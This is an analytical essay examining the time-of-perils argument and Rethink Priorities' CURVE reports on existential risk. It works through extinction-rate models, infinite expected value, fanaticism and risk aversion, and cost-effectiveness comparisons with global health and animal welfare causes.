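By default, the model sets the risk after the peril at 0.01% a year forever, a tenth of the 0.1% that the Stern Review on climate change used. As *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out, Stern's rate gives humanity less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving for 10,000 years.

But 0.01% a year is still very high over long periods. A commenter called Dan, in *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, calculated that at this rate the chance of surviving another million years is about 10^-43. He said this "basically amounts to assuming that long-lived technologically advanced civilization is impossible". Most people would give a civilisation that had already lasted two million years a decent chance of reaching three million, but the model again puts the chance at about 10^-43.

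This is a serious objection, because the people who make the time-of-perils case have such long futures in mind. *The discount rate is not zero* argues that long-run risk will stay well above zero and estimates that humanity can expect about 8,200 more years, close to the 8,089 in the worked case. Carl Shulman's prediction that risk will approach zero comes from his reply to this post, *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'* (2022). Asked for a number, he guessed one in a million per century, about the rate at which he would expect to encounter alien civilisations. He set aside the possibility that the world is a computer simulation that someone could switch off, which he called a hole in the argument.

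One in a million per century is about one in 100 million per year, a ten-thousandth of the model's default. At that rate, humanity would last about 100 million years on average after the peril. In the worked case, with constant value, removing one ten-thousandth of one year's risk would be worth about 18 world-years instead of 0.0018. With cubic growth, each tenfold fall in the later risk multiplies the value by about 10,000, so a ten-thousandfold fall would raise it from about 11,000 world-years to 10^20. The last figure is unrealistic because it assumes that growth continues at the same pace for a hundred million years, but it does show that the twenty scenarios put no useful upper limit on the value of reducing risk.

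Muñoz Morán accepted much of this. He said that a tiny risk "might be more realistic", though he had no strong intuitions about how risk would behave over centuries, let alone millennia, and thought it could rise as well as fall. He added that a risk of 0.01% a year means a 99% chance of surviving each century, which doesn't sound especially pessimistic. He welcomed the idea of a time of perils followed by decaying risk, and encouraged readers to try other settings in the notebook he published with the report (Muñoz Morán, 2023).

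Shulman's guess helps the case only if the danger never comes back. Thorstad has argued that it matters which version of the hypothesis people find likely, since risk might fall by a factor of 10,000 but still occasionally return to about its present level. Suppose the safe period has Shulman's risk, except that one century in every 10,000 years has a 20% chance of extinction. Humanity would then last about 50,000 years after the first peril instead of 100 million, and the action in the worked case would be worth about 0.009 world-years instead of 18. So the action's value depends much more on the long-run average risk than on the risk in a typical quiet century.

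### When the value is finite

Muñoz Morán also proves that the value of reducing risk is finite in all his scenarios, even if the universe lasts for ever. The proof compares each year's contribution to V with the contribution of the year before. The ratio is the growth in value times the chance of surviving the year:

(vₜ₊₁ / vₜ) × (1 − rₜ₊₁)

If the ratio of each contribution to the one before it settles below 1, the contributions have a finite sum. Cubic growth slows to about 0.3% a year after 1,000 years and to 0.01% after 30,000 years, when it equals the annual risk. From then on, the falling chance of survival outweighs the growth. The same eventually happens with any polynomial growth and any lasting risk above zero.

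The proof fails if value grows exponentially without a cap, or if risk falls to zero. If risk started at 0.2229% a year and halved every century for ever, humanity would have a more than 70% chance of never dying out, and the expected value of the future would be infinite. If risk fell to zero slowly enough, the value could still be finite. In the table, however, the exponential-decay row is close to the row for constant risk, so the default risk must fall slowly or not very far. In his replies, Muñoz Morán noted that physics may impose a limit anyway, because the universe may not support life for ever and humanity can reach only a limited amount of matter.

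Even a minuscule credence in one scenario can overshadow the others. A one-in-a-million credence in the time of perils with cubic growth contributes over a hundred times as much to expected value as the scenario with constant risk and constant value. Rethink Priorities concludes from the proof that such a small credence won't overshadow the others, but this is true only in the sense that no scenario has infinite value.

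Uncertainty about long-run risk can overturn even the finite result. Dan gave an example in which extinction risk per century is constant but unknown, with every level from 0% to 100% equally likely. The chance of surviving n centuries is then 1/(n + 1). For a million years this is about one in 10,000, compared with 10^-43 under the default, because a civilisation that has survived that long probably has a low risk. The expected number of centuries is ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which grows without limit. So the expected length of the future is infinite, even though humanity is certain to die out eventually.

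St Jules made the same point more generally. Even if every possible path has a minimum risk above zero, the expected value can be infinite if that minimum might be arbitrarily close to zero. Whether it is infinite depends on how much probability is given to minimums near zero. A firm minimum, such as the risk from alien encounters that Shulman raised, would keep the value finite. St Jules thought anyone who ruled out infinite value altogether would have to be overconfident.

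Uncertainty about future risk matters a great deal even when everything is finite. Suppose the yearly risk after the time of perils is equally likely to be 0.01% or one in 100 million. Humanity's expected future is then about 50 million years. Calculating it from the average of the two risks gives only 20,000 years.

Christian Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), which helped persuade Muñoz Morán to include cubic growth, shows that even a small credence in low future risk can be enough to make reducing existential risk very valuable. Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would, on a deliberately cautious estimate, raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by two in 100 trillion. The paper assumes that people then spread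 out from the Earth at a tenth of the speed of light, and that the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. Each year there is some chance of an event that cancels the benefit, either because humanity dies out anyway or because another intelligent species would have taken its place.

The two options are equally good if the chance of such an event is about 0.0135% a year. The risk work is about three times as good at 0.01% and about 33,000 times as good at 0.001%. If humanity never leaves the solar system, the risk work is better only if the chance is below about one in 80 million a year.

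Tarsney then allows for uncertainty by assuming only a one-in-a-thousand chance that people settle the stars and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the yearly rate is one in a million or lower. This is enough to make work on existential risk about 47 times as good as public health, even if the rate is 0.1% a year in all other cases. Muñoz Morán called modelling uncertainty "an excellent next step", but each of his twenty scenarios uses one fixed path for risk.

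## What the two reports imply for choosing between causes

Anyone choosing between causes needs to know how likely the time-of-perils case is and how valuable reducing existential risk would be if it were true. Neither report multiplies that probability by that value, but the calculation is short.

The action in the worked case removes one ten-thousandth of a single year's extinction risk. If risk and value stay constant, it is worth 0.0001 world-years. In a time of perils, its value depends on the later risk and on whether the world's value keeps growing. The credences used here are 0.56% and 0.00038%, two of Bernard's illustrative results from multiplying the probabilities of his premises.

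| After the peril | Value if true (world-years) | Value × 0.56% | Value × 0.00038% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0.01% a year, constant value | 0.0018 | 0.00001 | 0.000000007 |
| Risk of one in 100 million a year, constant value | 18 | 0.1 | 0.00007 |
| Risk of 0.01% a year, cubic growth | 10,900 | 61 | 0.04 |
| Risk of one in 100 million a year, cubic growth | 10^20 | 6 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^14 |

If value is constant and later risk is very low, how much the time of perils adds depends on how sceptical a person is about it. The higher credence adds 0.1 world-years, a thousand times the constant-risk figure, while the lower one adds 0.00007, which is less than that figure. The added value equals the constant-risk figure at a credence of about one in 180,000. At Muñoz Morán's default later risk, the time of perils adds very little at either credence unless value grows.

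The scenario with cubic growth and very low later risk has a large expected value even for a sceptic. It also assumes that growth continues for a hundred million years, which should lower the credence further. But even if someone multiplied the 0.00038% by a one-in-a-billion chance that this assumption holds, the scenario would still add about 400,000 world-years.

### Small chances and tiny ones

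Relying only on this argument means acting on probabilities below 1%. Bernard adds that it may also require a fanatical decision theory, under which a tiny probability of enormous value can determine the choice. These are different worries, because people sensibly act on 1% chances all the time, for example when they insure their homes. With a 1% chance, the doubts are whether the number is right and how much money to stake on it. With a one-in-a-billion chance, nobody can tell whether the true figure is a thousand times smaller, and a great many far-fetched stories could be given a probability that high. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a stranger who claims magical powers and offers an astronomical reward tomorrow for your wallet today. A person who always maximises expected value may have to hand over the wallet.

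Someone with a credence of 0.56% in the time-of-perils case faces both worries. The action in the worked case has a one in 4.5 million chance of preventing extinction in the year it takes effect. Multiplying that by the 0.56% credence and by the 80% chance of surviving the rest of the peril gives about a one in a billion chance that the action leads to the long, safe future.

One reply is to consider everyone's efforts together, as people do when they explain why it makes sense to vote. If all the work on existential risk lowered this century's risk by one percentage point, it would have about a one-in-18,000 chance of securing that future. This is a good reply to the worry that each project is small, but it doesn't help with the low credence in a time of perils. If there is no such period, none of the projects would secure that vast future.

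### Whether to follow expected value

In *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, Jack Malde, writing as JKM (2023), accepts most of the criticism but still puts existential risk first. He grants that reducing it may be overwhelmingly valuable only if value grows fast, dangerous periods are few and the best projects have lasting effects, and he doubts that these conditions are likely. But he finds expected value the best-supported rule, partly because of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some quantity. The theorem doesn't specify the quantity. Someone could meet its conditions while caring less and less about each additional trillion lives, so the theorem alone doesn't require anyone to accept the bottom row of the table.

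Malde deals with his remaining doubts by giving each moral theory a credence and choosing the action with the highest average moral worth across them. Since he gives expected value the most credence, he expects this method to recommend reducing existential risk if the expected value of doing so is high enough. But the method favours whichever theory assigns the largest stakes, even when its credence is small. The method applies expected-value reasoning to moral theories, so it can't reassure someone who objects to fanaticism itself.

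Risk aversion is the main alternative in the CURVE sequence, but its different forms favor different causes. Rethink Priorities describes people who give extra weight to the worst outcomes, people who dislike spending money that does nothing or does harm, and people who avoid bets whose probabilities they can't estimate well. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory models the first form by adjusting the probabilities. A simple version squares the chance of getting the better outcome.

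Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of a good future and will otherwise die out. If we account for caution by squaring that probability, 0.8 becomes 0.64, and a small improvement in the odds counts 1.6 times as much as in an ordinary expected value calculation, so caution makes preventing extinction look better. But if the good future is the vast one, and its probability is only 0.45% (a 0.56% credence times an 80% chance of survival), the same small improvement counts less than a hundredth as much as before.

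The result changes much more if a person squares the chance that their own action makes the difference. One in a billion becomes one in a billion billion, and the 0.1 world-years in the table becomes a ten-billionth of a world-year. But with cubic growth, the action would still be worth about 600 million world-years after the same squaring. On these numbers, Malde is right to complain that risk aversion doesn't even avoid fanaticism.

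Ignoring every probability below some threshold does avoid it, but the result then depends on how people divide up the work. With a threshold of one in a million, a single action with a one-in-a-billion chance of success is ignored. A foundation that funds ten thousand such actions has a one-in-100,000 chance of success, so its programme counts in full.

Contractualism rejects maximising altogether and holds that people should act in ways they can justify to each person affected. Rethink Priorities argues that it favours the most reliable global health work over work on existential risk, even when that work has a higher expected value. Malde replies that contractualism can favour spending a billion dollars to save one life for certain over spending it to save far more lives with near certainty. He also reports that Rethink Priorities' leaders plan to use several decision theories side by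 side.

The argument about decision theory matters less if the credence in the time of perils is low enough. Defenders of existential risk work sometimes say that they need only a small credence in it, perhaps one in a million. Thorstad accepts the arithmetic but says they still have to justify that credence. He thinks the hypothesis describes such an unusual path for risk that, without an argument for it, it might deserve a credence below one in a million, or even one in a billion. He also prefers to combine several doubts instead of looking for a single decisive one. If the best long-term work seems 10^15 times better than the alternatives, a credence of one in 100,000 reduces that to 10^10, and doubts about ethics or the quality of the future reduce it further.

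This strategy works well against the constant-value case, where the payoff is only about five orders of magnitude above the constant-risk figure. Against the bottom row of the table, it would have to offset 24 orders of magnitude. A credence below one in a billion also seems hard to defend for the AI version, since its supporters have argued for it, even if several steps of the argument are weak.

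### What the money buys

Comparing causes also requires an estimate of what it costs to reduce existential risk. Laura Duffy provides one in a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities on the near-term case for existential risk work. She counts only people living in the next 120 to 180 years and assumes a population and quality of life close to today's. She then considers twelve ways a $100 million project might turn out, allowing for the chance that it does nothing or makes things worse, and measures the reduction in risk in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

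| Use of the money | Expected risk reduction per $1 billion (basis points) | Healthy years per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | – | 19 |
| Existential risk, most cautious scenario | 0.2 | 13 |
| Existential risk, middling scenario | 1.6 | 188 |
| Existential risk, optimistic but possible scenario | 7.2 | 844 |
| Existential risk, scenario Duffy calls implausible | 567 | 67,125 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens, low moral weight | – | 73 |
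| Cage-free campaigns for hens, Rethink Priorities' moral weight | – | 1,132 |

Existential risk work is about ten times as good as malaria nets if $1 billion removes 1.5 basis points of risk. It is ten times as good as the hen campaigns only in the implausible scenario, when the benefits to hens are converted to healthy human years at Rethink Priorities' own weights. Risk aversion weakens the case further. If a project has a 45% chance of doing harm when it has any effect, it is worse than doing nothing for a donor who is even slightly averse to making no difference or a negative one. So near-term reasons can make existential risk work a good use of money, but they don't put it far above everything else.

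At Duffy's threshold of $1 billion for a reduction of 1.5 basis points, the action in the worked case would cost a little over $1 million. Spent on malaria nets, that money would buy about 25,000 healthy years. With constant risk, the action is worth 680,000 healthy years, nearly thirty times as many. A 0.56% credence in the version of the time of perils with very low later risk and constant value adds another 680 million, so even this small credence increases the action's expected value about a thousandfold.

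However, the price could be far too low. Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) reworks an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who imagined spending $250 billion to cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for another million years. One of their three ways of estimating the risk gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved.

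Thorstad points out that this ignores background risk, the risk that humanity dies out in some other way. If the total risk is 20% per century, the people saved from a pandemic will probably not have a million years of descendants, and the cost per year of life rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. He also objects to assuming that money spent now lowers the risk in every later century. If it lowers only this century's risk, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000. Even with a total risk of only 1% per century, an action that works for one century costs $1,800 to $5,000, compared with his benchmark of about $100 for the best global health charities.

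Thorstad also criticizes a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that if the Earth could support 10^16 future lives, then cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. But this treats the total risk over a billion years as one number that people today can change. Thorstad notes that for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk has to be below about two in a million in every century. Many people who share Bostrom's concerns put this century's risk at 15% to 20%.

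A time of perils, which Thorstad sets aside for most of the paper, would undo much of his correction. If nearly all the danger ended with this century, Bostrom's shortcut would be reasonable, and $18 to $50 would be about right for the pandemic work. But a 0.56% credence in such a future brings the cost down only to about $3,000 to $9,000, still far above $100. At Duffy's threshold price, the same credence made existential risk work tens of thousands of times better than malaria nets. The results differ mainly because the pandemic programme removes only about a hundredth of a basis point of risk for $250 billion, which is tens of thousands of times less per dollar than at Duffy's threshold price. So the ranking of causes depends as much on how much risk a dollar removes as on the credence in a time of perils, and the evidence on risk removed per dollar is no better.

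### How far ahead an estimate can reach

Both calculations trust an estimate about the distant future as much as one about next year. Bernard questions this in another report, Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*. He treats an estimate of an action's effect as a noisy signal and combines it with a prior expectation that the effect is close to zero. The weight on the estimate is

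prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

so as the noise grows, the result shrinks towards zero. Using data from trials in development economics, Bernard finds that an estimate keeps 10% of its value after 561 years and 1% after 6,168 years, though he warns that these figures are very sensitive to modelling choices.

Both figures fit a weight of about 62/(62 + t) for an effect t years away. The data come nowhere near supporting that rule over a hundred million years, but extending it that far gives a sense of how much this weighting could matter. The 18 world-years in the table would shrink to about 0.00015, barely more than the constant-risk figure. The payoff with cubic growth would still be about 2 × 10^13, down from 10^20.

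Vasco Grilo objected that Bernard keeps the variance of the prior constant while the noise grows. If the range of real effects that people should expect widens over time as fast as the noise, the estimate loses no weight. One could also argue that most actions matter less in ten million years than in ten, in which case distant estimates deserve even less weight than Bernard gives them. Trials of development programmes can't settle this. Malde doubts how far their results apply to other kinds of work, and they seem especially unlikely to apply to extinction, which is permanent, whereas the benefits of a cash grant may fade.

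The sequence ends with the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, a tool for comparing causes (Rethink Priorities, 2023). Users enter a range of values for each uncertain quantity, and the software draws 150,000 combinations and calculates the outcome of each. By default, it counts only the next thousand years, to about 3023, and limits the population to what the Earth can support. If users extend the period, reducing existential risk has a higher expected value than the other causes. The result depends mostly on when humanity dies out and how fast it spreads through space.

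With a long future, however, 150,000 samples are far too few. The estimate for existential risk swings between positive and negative from one run to the next and settles only after billions of samples, because actions to reduce the risk so rarely change the outcome. In the worked case, the action has a one-in-4.5-million chance of preventing extinction, so in about 97% of runs it would make no difference in any of the 150,000 simulated futures. The cut-off avoids this problem, but it also excludes nearly all the value that the time-of-perils case relies on, so the choice of cut-off largely determines which cause to choose.

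Rethink Priorities also warns that the model treats its uncertain quantities as independent. If projects were most likely to backfire in the futures where humanity spreads fastest, the expected value of the work could become hugely negative, and drawing more samples from the model would not reveal this.

### Other ways to affect the long run

Malde proposes looking for projects whose effects last and which nobody else would soon have carried out anyway. The effects of preventing extinction often don't last, because a civilisation that survives this decade can still die out in the next. He suggests looking for moments when the world settles into one of several lasting states. The development of very powerful AI might be one, if whoever builds it can lock in the values that guide the future. Another might be the creation of conscious digital beings, whose level of welfare could be hard to change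 once they had spread. He calls these ideas very speculative and concedes that a better lasting state is worth little if humanity dies out soon afterwards.

The value of locking in a better future is the extra chance of getting it, times how much better each year is, times how many years it lasts. Only the number of years depends on low risk, but it does so just as much as the time-of-perils case does. Malde's approach therefore doesn't assume that people can greatly reduce the risk of extinction, but it still relies on the doubtful claims that AI will hold to its goals and keep other dangers away for a very long time. Digital beings that could outlive humanity would be a partial exception.

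In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023), Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden instead ask whether only extinction has such lasting effects. They divide the share of all future lives that a disaster would eliminate by the share of present lives it would eliminate. For extinction, both shares are 100%, so the ratio is one. If a disaster kills a quarter of humanity and the population later recovers, the ratio is close to zero. If the population stays a quarter smaller for ever, the ratio is one again. They assume that governments already spend their safety budgets sensibly from the point of view of people alive today. Under that assumption, a donor who cares equally about all generations does as much good per dollar by preventing the permanent loss of a quarter of humanity as by preventing extinction.

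Whether populations recover from a disaster depends on why people have children. In a model where natural resources limit the population, populations recover, but a lasting increase in resources also raises the population permanently. In the standard economic model of family size, the losses can be permanent and even proportionally larger than the original shock. If a disaster destroys people and capital in equal proportion, each survivor has as much capital as before and no economic reason to have more children, so the population stays smaller. Programmes that save lives and add to capital in the same proportion could therefore be at least as cost-effective as preventing extinction.

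Alexandrie and Eden urge considerable caution about their cost estimates, which require the forces that determine family size to stay stable far into the future. This is a strong assumption even over a few centuries. Their result is also least convincing in the scenario with the largest potential benefit. If humanity fills whatever space it can reach, room and resources will limit the population, and a loss today will eventually make little difference to how many people live.
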